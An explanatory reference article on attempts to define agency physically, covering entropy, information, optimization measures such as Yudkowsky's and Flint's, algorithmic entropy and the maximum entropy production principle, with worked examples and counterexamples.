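# Physical accounts of agency: thermodynamics, information and goals

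## What a physical definition of agency would have to do

An agent, in the ordinary sense, is something that acts toward goals of its own. People and dogs are agents, bacteria may be, and rocks are not. Some physicists, and some biologists and computer scientists who borrow their tools, have tried to state this difference in terms of energy, entropy and information, without relying on words like "belief" or "intention". They have variously focused on how a system dissipates energy, how it uses information, whether it reproduces or maintains itself, and how far it keeps its options open.

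The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman set out the puzzle behind these attempts in a statement for the website Edge. A bacterium swims toward water with more glucose and gets food. People readily describe this as something the bacterium does. But the bacterium is a physical system, and physics, as Kauffman puts it, has no "doings", only happenings. The equations of motion for its molecules do not distinguish acts from other motions.

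The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) compares the energy needed to move people by speech and by force. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule of sound energy and can set millions of people travelling to another country. Pushing the same people there would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. This difference does not isolate agency, since a loose stone can also release a large store of energy by setting off an avalanche. The philosopher Denis Walsh, whom Barandiaran quotes, offers a better clue. He says that in a goal-directed system the means depend on the goal, so the means change when conditions change. If a road is closed, for example, the travellers take another. This does not isolate agency either, because water also gets round a boulder and reaches the sea.

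### Who needs the definition

Biologists already use the concept of agency. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, describe living systems as agents with intrinsic goals, such as staying alive, growing and replicating, and hold that these goals distinguish organisms from most non-living systems. Anyone who studies the origin of life then has to say where in the chemistry the goals begin. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, find no consensus on the threshold at which a merely self-organizing or goal-directed system becomes an agent.

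Philosophers traditionally tied action to intention, which works for humans but poorly for anything simpler. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, contrasts that tradition with a newer one that grounds agency in self-maintenance, and argues that only the newer one can cover groups or combinations of people and machines. Agency also matters to philosophers of physics because agents figure in some debates over how to interpret quantum mechanics. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, sort existing accounts from weak ones, which count every interacting system as an agent, to strong ones, which require some minimal consciousness. They take a middle position, defining an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. This definition is still broad enough that, on their reading, a system of four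 electrons could in principle qualify.

Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, approach agency through optimization. *The ground of optimization* proposes defining an optimizer, roughly, as a system that brings some part of the world into a small set of target states from many starting points and despite disturbances. *Defining optimization*, a research group's statement of the problem, traces the danger of powerful AI to its ability to optimize its environment strongly, and reports that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, asks whether features of the universe such as conservation of energy and the growth of entropy would help to build a theory of optimizers and agents, and how one could tell whether a machine-learning system contains either. In AXRP's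 *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, an alignment researcher, discusses how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar.

### The physical vocabulary

A cup of coffee cools until it is the same temperature as the room. The two are then in thermal equilibrium, with no net flow of heat between them. A candle flame, by contrast, lasts only while wax vapour and oxygen keep flowing into it. Physicists say a system is far from equilibrium when a continuing flow of energy or matter keeps it away from equilibrium. Such systems often show large-scale patterns, and Barandiaran's examples include whirls, hurricanes and lasers. A rock is ordered in a different way, because chemical bonds hold it together without any continuing flow of energy or matter.

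A microstate of the coffee specifies where every molecule is and how fast it moves. Nobody can measure one, so physicists describe the coffee by a macrostate (its volume, temperature and so on), which covers an enormous number of microstates. Describing a system by groups of microstates is called coarse-graining. For a tray of 100 coins, the microstate could be the full list of heads and tails, and the macrostate the number of heads. Exactly one list has 100 heads, while about 10²⁹ lists have fifty. If the tray is shaken for a while, the count ends up near fifty because about 96 in every 100 lists have between forty and sixty heads.

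The thermodynamic entropy of a body, measured in joules per kelvin, grows with the number of microstates that its macrostate covers. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, apart from small, brief fluctuations. The entropy of one part can fall if the entropy of the rest rises by at least as much. Bacteria stay orderly without violating the second law because they export entropy to their surroundings. Refrigerators also do this when they cool their contents and warm the kitchen, so a local fall in entropy does not prove agency.

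Energy differs in how usable it is. The Atlantic holds vastly more thermal energy than a car battery, but a ship at the same temperature as the water cannot turn its propeller with it. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that a machine can turn into work at a given temperature. For a system of fixed volume it is

F = U − TS,

where U is the system's energy, T the temperature in kelvin and S the thermodynamic entropy. The fall in F sets the upper limit on the work that anyone can extract at that temperature.

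Dissipation is work lost irreversibly, usually as heat. If someone drags a heavy box across the floor and back, the box is as it was before once the floor has cooled. Its free energy has not changed, so all the work has gone into warming the room. In general, the dissipated work is W − ΔF, the work put in minus the gain in free energy. Total entropy rises by the dissipated work divided by the temperature, so dissipating 100 joules in a room at 300 kelvin raises it by a third of a joule per kelvin.

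A drive is an outside influence that keeps doing work on a system, such as a hand pushing a swing, light, or an oscillating electric field. A burner under a pan of water supplies heat, not work, but it can also keep the water far from equilibrium.

Information needs a different measure. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone in a windowless office wonders about today. The uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin. This quantity is the Shannon entropy, written H, and it applies to any probability distribution, whatever the distribution is about. Now a colleague walks in with an umbrella, wet or dry. If wet umbrellas go perfectly with rain, a glance removes the whole bit. If the sign misleads on one day in ten, rainy or not, the glance removes only about 0.53 bits. The number of bits removed is the mutual information between umbrella and weather,

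I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information measures correlation and nothing more. The temperature of a rock in the sun carries information about the weather, and the rock makes no use of it. For Bartlett and colleagues this is exactly where life differs: measures of information usefully describe many non-living systems, but organisms use information to stay alive.

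### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives a standard statement of the informal notion that the physical proposals try to capture. It starts from a deliberately uncontroversial description of an agent as a system that does something by itself according to certain goals or norms within a specific environment, and draws three conditions from that description.

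One requirement is individuality: a system must be distinct from its surroundings and must set that boundary itself. A cell qualifies because it produces its own membrane, but a gas confined by a container does not. Barandiaran and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that the alternative leads to an infinite regress. If a system counts as an individual only because an observer marks it off, then the observer is also an agent, whose individuality depends on another observer, and so on.

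Next comes interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment. The obvious physical reading is that the agent supplies the energy. But a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. Statistical measures of influence do little better, since a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it follow almost the same path, apart from a split second at the edge. The authors therefore settle for something weaker than causation, namely modulation. With x for the state of the agent and e for the state of the environment, their scheme is

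dx/dt = F_Q(x, e)

de/dt = G_Q(x, e)

Δp = H_T(x), with p in Q.

Here F, G and H are functions, unrelated to free energy or Shannon entropy. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike, as two coupled systems under a set of conditions Q. Only the last line introduces an asymmetry, because in it the agent's own state changes some of those conditions, p, over some interval T. The diver's leg muscles change the coupling from standing on rock to free fall, after which gravity moves the diver.

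The remaining condition is normativity. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, yet nobody regards them as actions, because they are not directed at any goal. A system with a norm can fail to meet it, as when a bacterium fails to find food, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravitation. In living things the norm arises from precariousness, since the processes that make up a cell run down unless the cell keeps doing certain things.

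A system must meet all three conditions at once. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth serves its needs, but the kitten is not the agent here because its mother is the one acting. A bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism meets all three. Together, the conditions define an agent as an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. This definition does not require life, so a self-sustaining network of habits or of patterns of brain activity might also qualify.

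Barandiaran and colleagues' account describes in words some things that a physicist would want to quantify. They concede that the modeller often chooses what counts as a change of parameter rather than an ordinary interaction between variables. Barzegar and colleagues complain that the account's conditions still rely on notions such as action and intentionality, and so are not fully naturalized. A physical definition would have to replace those notions with quantities that one could calculate.

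### The test cases

The same seven cases recur throughout this reference.

| Case | What keeps it going | Why it is a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Chemical bonds, with no flow of energy | A clear non-agent |
| Candle flame | Wax vapour and oxygen, which its own heat helps to draw in | Sustains itself, without any obvious goal |
| Convection cell or hurricane | Heat from a stove or a warm sea | Large-scale order that no one designed |
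| Thermostat | Electricity and human upkeep | Corrects deviations from a target that a person chose |
| Bacterium | Food that it reaches by swimming | About the simplest widely accepted agent |
| Chess program | A computer that people run | Pursues a goal very well, with no stake in its own survival |
| AI agent built on a language model | Computers that people run | Takes on many different goals in open surroundings |

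When a thin layer of liquid is heated from below, heat at first moves upward by conduction. Once the temperature difference is large enough, small fluctuations grow into rolling convection cells, which carry the heat faster than conduction did. The cells vanish if the temperature difference is removed. A tornado likewise disappears when the weather changes, and as Barandiaran writes, there is nothing it can do in order to "survive".

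Researchers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. An AI textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, quoted by Willison (2025), lists thermostats as agents alongside worms, companies and countries. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) says a thermostat is not an agent, because it only reacts and has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. In a test proposed in *Discovering Agents* (2022), the heater is rewired so that it cools the room. The thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde hold that a target imposed from outside is not enough for agency.

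*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes a goal-based agent as one that uses a model of its environment to judge whether possible actions achieve a given aim, and the chess program fits this description. Current AI agents combine a language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, with software that lets it run programs and use other tools. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines this kind of agency as persistent, goal-directed computation that works out what to do as it goes, with limited resources and in an environment that is not fully specified. Energy and self-maintenance play no part in this definition.

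### Three questions for each proposal

Does the proposal exclude flames and storms? Does it include the clear agents? Does it say what the goal is?

Flames and storms are harder to exclude than a rock, which almost any criterion rules out. López-Díaz and Gershenson object to definitions based on persistence or recovery because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. The flame is a difficult case even for the three conditions. Its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it, so it is arguably a small network of processes that sustain one another. If anything rules it out, it is that the flame hardly adjusts its interactions with its surroundings when they become unfavourable. Some physicists would not draw a line between such systems and agents. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the evolution of intelligent agents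 to the same physical drive toward ever more effective dissipation that governs all macroscopic processes. If that is right, it still leaves open what distinguishes the agents. The exclusion matters less for optimizers. *Defining optimization* accepts that any system that settles into a stable state from a range of starting points is an optimizer, though a boring one, and reserves the word "agent" for the more interesting class.

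A proposal can also be too strict. Requiring consciousness or explicit intentions excludes bacteria, and requiring agents to power their own movements excludes a gliding bird. A less obvious mistake is to measure only what a system happens to do. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* points out that a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when something prevents the body from carrying out its intended actions.

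Most definitions need outside assumptions to answer the question about the goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, observe that any system with outputs can be described as goal-directed. A rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of 20 degrees. Behaviour alone does not determine which goal a system has, because many goals are consistent with the same behaviour. They conclude that every judgement about agency depends on a frame of reference, which is a set of prior choices about the boundary, the causal variables, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adaptation.

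Barandiaran and colleagues describe the opposite ideal, a definition that an investigator could apply almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables to find the system and its environment, read off the norms and decide whether the system is an agent. They propose that the norms come from the system's continued existence. By Abel and colleagues' argument, choosing survival as the standard is itself part of a frame. That may be acceptable if the standard is the same for every system, but much less so if the investigator has to supply a new goal for each one, because the investigator would then be assuming the goals that the definition was meant to identify.

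## Thermodynamic entropy, Shannon entropy and the claim that optimizers reduce entropy

The claim that optimizing a system simply means lowering its entropy gets much of its appeal from confusing thermodynamic entropy with Shannon entropy. The argument for it is that an optimizer brings part of the world into a small set of target states, and entropy grows with the number of states a system might be in. If the claim were right, physics would already have a unit for optimization.

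### Two formulas

For a physical system that is in microstate i with probability pᵢ, the thermodynamic entropy is

S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If a macrostate covers W microstates and all are equally likely, this reduces to S = k ln W. Shannon entropy has the same form,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

but here i can number anything, such as the letters in a message. When the probabilities in both formulas refer to the same physical microstates, S = (k ln 2) H. One bit is then worth 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, a conversion that Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, use throughout.

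The two come apart for a distribution over chess positions. A position specifies which piece stands on which square, and leaves open how every molecule in the wood is moving. The thermodynamic entropy of the chess set therefore has two parts:

S = (k ln 2) [H(position) + H(microstate | position)].

The part inside the wood is larger by more than twenty orders of magnitude. If the players move the game to a phone, H(position) stays the same and S changes completely. Similarly, overwriting a gigabyte of random data with zeros removes eight billion bits of Shannon entropy, which converts to less than 10⁻¹³ joules per kelvin.

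A deck of cards has 52! possible orders, so sorting a well-shuffled one removes log₂(52!), or about 226 bits, of entropy. In thermodynamic units, that is 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per kelvin. Warming a gram of water by one degree near room temperature adds about 0.014 joules per kelvin, more than 10¹⁸ times as much. The person sorting the cards gives off roughly 100 joules of heat every second, and no thermometer could show that the cards are in order.

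The cards have as many molecular microstates in one order as in any other, so a sorted deck is not physically special. The 226 bits measure the uncertainty of someone who does not know the order, and that uncertainty is zero for anyone who has memorized it.

### From few states to low entropy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, connected minds with entropy in two essays of 2008. *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* argues that nobody can form accurate beliefs about a thing without observing it, and that any rational mind therefore does work in the thermodynamic sense, rather like a heat engine. *Measuring Optimization Power* puts a number on what such a mind achieves:

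optimization power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one / number of all outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the formula gives 2 bits. Sorting a deck into the only acceptable order gives 226 bits.

It is a short step from here to a general claim about entropy, which runs as follows.

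1. An optimizer takes a system from any of many starting states to one of a few target states.
2. If the possible states are equally likely, the entropy of a system is the logarithm of their number.
3. So the system has less entropy after the optimizer has acted.
4. So a fall in entropy is the physical mark of an optimizer.

The conclusion about the system's entropy holds only if the states counted are the same in both premises. If they are chess positions, the entropy that falls is an entropy of chess positions. The last line is a converse error, since things other than optimizers may also lower entropy.

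Yudkowsky avoids both mistakes. The quantity in the formula is an entropy relative to a preference ordering, and unlike thermodynamic entropy, it can easily fall for the universe as a whole. Suppose a single switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it to the safe position means getting rid of one bit of entropy, perhaps by sending a photon of waste heat into space. People care about the switch but not the photon, so they consider the result an improvement. If they cared equally about every variable, the second law would make optimization impossible.

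*The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint, describes optimization by how a system moves, without referring to preferences. An optimizing system reaches a few target states despite disturbances, and Flint calls the set of starting points from which it does so the basin of attraction. Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still converges on the right answer. A team building a house likewise recovers if a visitor removes some walls overnight. Billiard balls do not qualify, because moving one in mid-roll changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a satellite, which follows a different orbit if it is knocked out of its current one. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but water outside has no tendency to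 go back in. Flint treats a rock on a beach the same way, because its molecules stay bound together but do not converge on a target state from other starting points.

### A pond, a bowl and a tin of paint

A marble released anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom, and returns there after a push. Flint accepts the equivalent case of a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, but Flint considers this a difference of degree.

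A freezing pond is a bigger problem for the entropy version of the claim. Water releases about 334 joules per gram when it freezes at 273 kelvin, so each gram loses about 1.2 joules per kelvin of entropy, or 1.3 × 10²³ bits. That is more than 10²⁰ times the reduction achieved by the card sorter. A candle flame returns to its usual shape after a draught, and it also seems to meet Flint's definition, with the burning wick as the basin and the steady flame as the target.

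The opposite error occurs when someone stirs blue paint into white until the tin is evenly light blue. The stirrer has a goal and reaches it reliably, yet the mixing raises thermodynamic entropy. Nearly all arrangements of the pigment particles look evenly mixed, so if every arrangement counts equally, Yudkowsky's formula gives the stirrer almost no bits. Flint considers the universe's drift toward equilibrium at most an extremely weak case of optimization, because the states of maximum entropy make up almost the whole basin. The same reasoning would exclude mixing the paint.

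The stirrer can still score well as an optimizer, but only if someone chooses a suitable baseline or suitable variables, and entropy does not determine that choice. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows the baseline to be a default distribution of what would happen if nobody acted. Two colours left alone in a tin would still be largely separate an hour later, so an even mixture is unlikely under that baseline. Alternatively, one can describe the paint by the colour of each spoonful, so that an even mixture becomes one pattern among a vast number.

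Other criteria distinguish the stirrer from the pond better. Yudkowsky says that describing something as an optimizer is justified only when no better description avoids doing so. A coin that always lands heads, for example, can be described without saying that it wants heads. This criterion excludes the pond, because chemistry and the weather are enough to explain its freezing, but Yudkowsky concedes that it depends more on what an observer knows than on physics. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need to treat human beings as optimizers either.

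Flint proposes a more physical criterion, retargetability, which asks whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot carry the ball uphill, but no such change will make a valley without a robot do so. A small turn of the dial also retargets the thermostat, so retargetability does not settle whether the goal is the system's own. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, makes the remaining distinction in ordinary language, saying that agents are "trying" to bring changes about and the rolling ball is not.

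### Why the whole world cannot converge

In classical mechanics, an isolated system in a given microstate has exactly one future, and no two microstates have the same future. These reversible laws rule out a machine that sorts any deck of cards and always leaves itself and its surroundings in the same final microstate. Such a machine would bring all 52! possible orders to one microstate, and running the laws backward from there could not recover the original order. For continuous motion, the corresponding result is Liouville's theorem, by which a region of possible microstates keeps its volume as it evolves, however much its shape changes.

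Yudkowsky's switch gives the simplest way around this. Suppose the surroundings have two states, a and b. The transitions (0, a) → (1, a) and (1, a) → (1, a) cannot both occur, because two different starting states would end in the same state. But (0, a) → (1, b) and (1, a) → (1, a) can both occur. The switch ends at 1 in both cases, and the final state of the surroundings depends on where the switch started.

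This constrains Flint's definition, which applies to physically closed systems. If a configuration were a complete microstate, the basin would keep its volume as it evolved, and all of it would have to fit inside the target set. The target could then never be smaller than the basin, so no closed system would qualify. The definition works because it covers only some part of the universe, such as the bricks, and leaves out the motion of the air molecules that the builders warm up. Flint also grants that builders in a sealed chamber would eventually run out of power and that everything in it would decay to a uniform gas. The proposed remedies are to assume an outside power source or set a time limit.

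Liouville's theorem also means that entropy computed from exact microstates never changes. The entropy that rises under the second law is coarse-grained, meaning that it is computed after grouping microstates into cells. The region of possible microstates stretches and folds until it touches many more cells, and someone who knows only which cells it touches can no longer tell which microstates within them are possible.

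*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, by Daniel C with Aram Ebtekar, sorts the ways to narrow a subsystem's states according to where the entropy goes.

The entropy can leave as heat. For the deck at 300 kelvin, Landauer's bound sets the minimum heat at about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and the card sorter's body releases vastly more. The pond also releases heat into the cold air.

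The deck's entropy can move into memory. The sorter looks through the cards and ends up with a record of their original order, so 226 bits move from the deck to the record. Maxwell's demon, an imagined being that sorts gas molecules by watching them, works the same way.

Or the agent can draw on mutual information that it already has. Suppose a memory M holds a copy of the order of the deck D. Their joint entropy is

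H(M, D) = H(M) + H(D) − I(M; D) = 226 + 226 − 226 = 226 bits.

The agent now sorts the cards by following the record. H(D) and I(M; D) both drop to zero, H(M) stays at 226, and so does the total. The deck has lost all its uncertainty and no entropy has risen anywhere else. Ebtekar and Hutter write the full sequence with x for the original order and 0 for a blank memory or a sorted deck, memory first:

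(0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0).

The agent copies the order into its memory and then uses the copy to clear the original. Both steps are one-to-one and therefore reversible. A further step to (0, 0) would be irreversible, because every x would end in the same state. The second step could sort the original reversibly only because the first had stored a copy in memory.

### The entropy of a single state

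The card sharp is still a problem because the same deck has an entropy of zero for the sharp and 226 bits for everyone else. Many people accept that entropy depends on the observer, and a 2024 Quanta Magazine article described it as less a fact about the world than a reflection of our ignorance. Daniel C objects that the work a demon can still do depends on how much free memory it has left, which an onlooker cannot alter by changing their mind.

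Algorithmic entropy is meant to remove the onlooker. It starts from the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed general-purpose computer. Ebtekar and Hutter adopt a definition due to the computer scientist Péter Gács,

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x),

where x is the cell of the coarse description that contains the system's microstate and π(x) is the volume of that cell. If the cell is an ordinary macrostate, a hundred quantities given to a dozen digits each take only a few thousand bits to write down. The volume then dominates, and the formula gives Boltzmann's entropy. For small cells of equal volume only K matters. A short program can print a sorted deck, while almost every shuffled order needs a program of about 226 bits or more. No probabilities enter.

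For a gas at equilibrium in a box, the algorithmic entropy nearly equals the value from the Gibbs formula given at the start of this section, because the distribution is easy to describe and almost any state drawn from it is typical. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that where the two disagree, the algorithmic version is physically correct. Suppose a robot flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Someone who computes the free energy from the probabilities will predict about half a charge of work, but the robot will deliver a full charge or nothing. Similarly, if some data contain a pattern that nobody has noticed, a good compression program could use it to extract more work than the probabilistic calculation allows, which would seem to break the second law. The card sharp's knowledge of the order must be stored in a brain, which is part of the physical system.

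The new quantity has its own second law. Apart from small corrections, the chance that it falls by more than n bits is below 2⁻ⁿ, so a fall of a thousand bits, or 10⁻²⁰ joules per kelvin, essentially never happens.

Compressibility also affects the three ways an agent can offset a reduction in entropy. Daniel C points out that an agent that finds a pattern in the entropy it is about to release can compress it first and release less, and that compressible measurements take up less memory. If a short computer program with a short seed shuffled a deck of cards, the order may look random, but anyone with the program and the seed already has, in effect, a copy of it.

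Using K has two drawbacks. First, it is uncomputable. Any program that prints x sets an upper bound on K, but no general method can establish a large lower bound. Second, K depends on the choice of computer. Ebtekar and Hutter consider two computers that need 12 gibibytes of programs to translate between them, far more than in any practical case they know of, and find that the entropies still differ by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. That difference is negligible for a gram of water. But even a one-kilobyte translator has 8,000 bits, about 35 times the entropy of the shuffled deck. The case that this entropy is objective is therefore strong for heat but much weaker for cards and chess positions, where people more often speak of optimization. Ebtekar and Hutter hope to show that the laws of physics favour certain simple computers and so determine which strings count as simple.

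Daniel C equates the capacity to do work with the capacity to optimize. Ebtekar and Hutter illustrate this with an "information engine" whose fuel is compressible data. Its 120-bit memory starts as mostly zeros. The engine swaps some zeros for the contents of a nearby site, copies a genome onto the cleared site, exchanges its accumulated waste for a fresh compressible string, and compresses that string to recover its zeros. Every step is reversible, but the engine runs out of zeros if it keeps picking up incompressible strings.

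A system can have plenty of capacity to do work without having a goal, as a charged battery shows. Agents also don't always aim at states of low algorithmic entropy. A novelist spends months filling a blank notebook, and the full notebook needs a much longer description than the blank one.

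## Maximum entropy production as a proposed drive toward organization

Some physicists and ecologists look for the origin of organization in how fast a system produces entropy, rather than in a fall in entropy. A driven system may have more than one possible steady state, in which its large-scale properties stay constant while energy or matter keeps flowing through it. According to their maximum entropy production principle, such a system settles into the steady state that produces entropy fastest.

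Convection cells in a liquid between a hot plate and a cold one show why the proposal is appealing. The laws of motion would also allow conduction alone, but the cells carry more heat and so produce more entropy. *Dissipation + Utilization = Self-Organization* adds the example of methane and oxygen, which react very slowly until a spark sets off combustion. If all driven systems behaved like this, organized flows would arise because they dissipate energy faster.

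### The second law and Prigogine's minimum

The second law does not imply the maximum entropy production principle. It requires total entropy to rise but, as *Entropy production selects nonequilibrium states in multistable systems* points out, does not say how fast a system approaches equilibrium. A lump of coal obeys the law whether it burns tonight or lies in a cellar for a century. The principle holds that a system maximizes its rate of entropy production, not its own entropy. In a steady state, the system's entropy is constant because the system exports entropy as fast as it produces it.

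The principle also seems to contradict a theorem that the chemist Ilya Prigogine proved in 1947, according to which entropy production near equilibrium is at a minimum. Consider a mixture of two gases between a hot wall and a cold one. The walls fix the temperature difference, which acts as a force X₁. The difference in composition, X₂, is free to change. Near equilibrium the flows of heat and matter are proportional to the forces:

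J₁ = L₁₁X₁ + L₁₂X₂

J₂ = L₁₂X₁ + L₂₂X₂.

The rate of entropy production is

σ = J₁X₁ + J₂X₂ = L₁₁X₁² + 2L₁₂X₁X₂ + L₂₂X₂².

The derivative of entropy production with respect to X₂ is 2(L₁₂X₁ + L₂₂X₂), or 2J₂. Entropy production is therefore lowest when J₂ = 0. This is the steady state, in which the gases have separated just enough for the net flow of matter to stop.

Near equilibrium, a maximum principle can hold alongside Prigogine's minimum principle because the two vary different quantities. Prigogine's theorem fixes one force and lets the other vary. A principle due to Hans Ziegler, who worked on the mechanics of materials, fixes all the forces and finds the flows that maximize σ, provided that σ also equals the sum of each flow times its force. The dispute is about systems far from equilibrium, such as convection cells, flames and bacteria, where flows are no longer proportional to forces.

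### Paltridge's climate model

Garth Paltridge, an atmospheric scientist, found the principle in the 1970s while trying to predict how much heat the air and oceans carry from the tropics toward the poles. The model divided the Earth into ten boxes and balanced the energy in each, but it had no equations for winds or currents, so Paltridge needed another way to determine the flows between boxes. After trying several other quantities, Paltridge found that the flows that maximized entropy production reproduced the observed climate well. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) describes the match with measured temperatures as approximate.

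The physicist Roderick Dewar reduces the calculation to two boxes in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem* (2003). Sunlight delivers power f to an equatorial box at temperature T₁, and a heat flow h passes from there to a polar box at T₂. Each box radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so T₁ is proportional to (f − h)^¼ and T₂ to h^¼. The heat flow produces entropy at the rate

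σ = h(1/T₂ − 1/T₁).

Entropy production is zero when no heat flows and when h = 0.5f, where the boxes are equally warm. It peaks at h ≈ 0.199f, which is the predicted flow.

The method doesn't require tuning h to the data, and researchers later applied it with some success to Mars and Saturn's moon Titan. But Paltridge chose entropy production only after other quantities had failed, which makes the original match less impressive. The prediction also depends on which entropy one counts. Sunlight leaves the Sun at about 5,700 kelvin, and its absorption on Earth produces far more entropy than the winds do. If the total includes that entropy, the maximum moves to h = 0.5f, which would make the poles as warm as the tropics. Dewar answers that only the entropy produced by matter should count, with radiation treated as an outside constraint, but leaves the calculation for matter and radiation together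 to future work.

### Dewar's derivation

Dewar tried to explain the principle using MaxEnt, a rule of inference due to the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Among the probability distributions consistent with what one knows, one chooses the distribution with the largest Shannon entropy. Dewar applied this rule to microscopic histories Γ, each of which specifies what every molecule does over a period τ.

The derivation begins by fixing the average densities of energy and matter at the start, and the average flows across the system's boundary. Under those constraints, MaxEnt makes the probability of a history proportional to exp(A), for some quantity A. Because energy and matter are conserved locally, Dewar can split A into a part that depends only on the two ends of the history and a part equal to τσ/2k, where σ is the rate at which that history produces entropy. Running the history backward leaves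 the first part alone and reverses the sign of the second, so

p(Γ) / p(reversed Γ) = exp(τσ/k).

A history that produces 10k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This relation is a version of the fluctuation theorem, which has independent support from theory and experiment. By itself, the theorem does not show that one steady state is more likely than another.

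Dewar lets the densities and flows vary and looks for the values that maximize the entropy of the histories. If one ignores fluctuations, this entropy is about ln W, where W is the number of histories that produce entropy at the average rate. Dewar then assumes that W increases with entropy production. On that assumption, the steady state that the most histories lead to also produces entropy fastest.

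In 2005 Dewar offered a second derivation, intended to hold far from equilibrium. It approximates the probability of a flow f by a bell curve around the average flow F, and combines this with the fluctuation theorem, which relates the probability of f to that of −f. Grinstein and Linsker, in *Comments on a derivation and application of the "maximum entropy production" principle* (2007), pointed out that the bell curve is accurate only near its centre. Both f and −f can be near F only if F is close to zero, so the argument works only near equilibrium.

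They illustrate the error with a process of τ steps. In each step, 1/τ of a unit of material moves right or left. The exact force needed to maintain an average flow F is τ arctanh F, whereas Dewar's formula gives τF/(1 − F²). At F = 0.1 the two differ by less than 1%. At F = 0.9, when material moves right in 95% of the steps, Dewar's value is more than three times the exact value.

*A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (Bruers, 2007) also finds that the main argument in Dewar's 2005 paper works only near equilibrium. It adds that, near equilibrium, Dewar's 2003 derivation leads to Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production instead of a maximum. Grinstein and Linsker acknowledge that the maximum entropy production principle could still be true even if the proof is faulty.

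### A chemical counterexample

Bruers (2007), in *Testing entropy production hypotheses in non-linear steady states*, constructs a reaction network that violates the principle. A supply A turns into a resource R. A consumer C makes more of itself from R, a predator P makes more of itself from both R and C, and C and P decay into waste W. The concentrations of A and W are constant. In a steady state, whatever enters from A leaves as W, so

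σ = (net rate of A → R) × ln(KA/W),

where K is the equilibrium constant for turning A into W. For a given A the logarithm is the same in every steady state, so the state with the fastest throughput produces the most entropy. With the rate constants that Bruers suggests and A = 3.06, the equations have five steady states.

| Steady state | Net rate of A → R | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
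| Neither consumer nor predator | 0 | Unstable: a trace of consumer multiplies |
| Consumer only | 2.56 | Unstable: a trace of predator multiplies |
| Consumer and predator, with more consumers | 2.21 | Recovers slowly |
| Consumer and predator, with fewer consumers | 2.16 | Unstable: moves away to another state |
| Predator only | 2.06 | Recovers more than three times as fast |

The state with the highest entropy production does not persist once a predator arrives. Of the two stable states, the one that produces less entropy recovers faster. Bruers also cites simulations in which a strongly heated liquid changes to a convection pattern that carries less heat than the old one.

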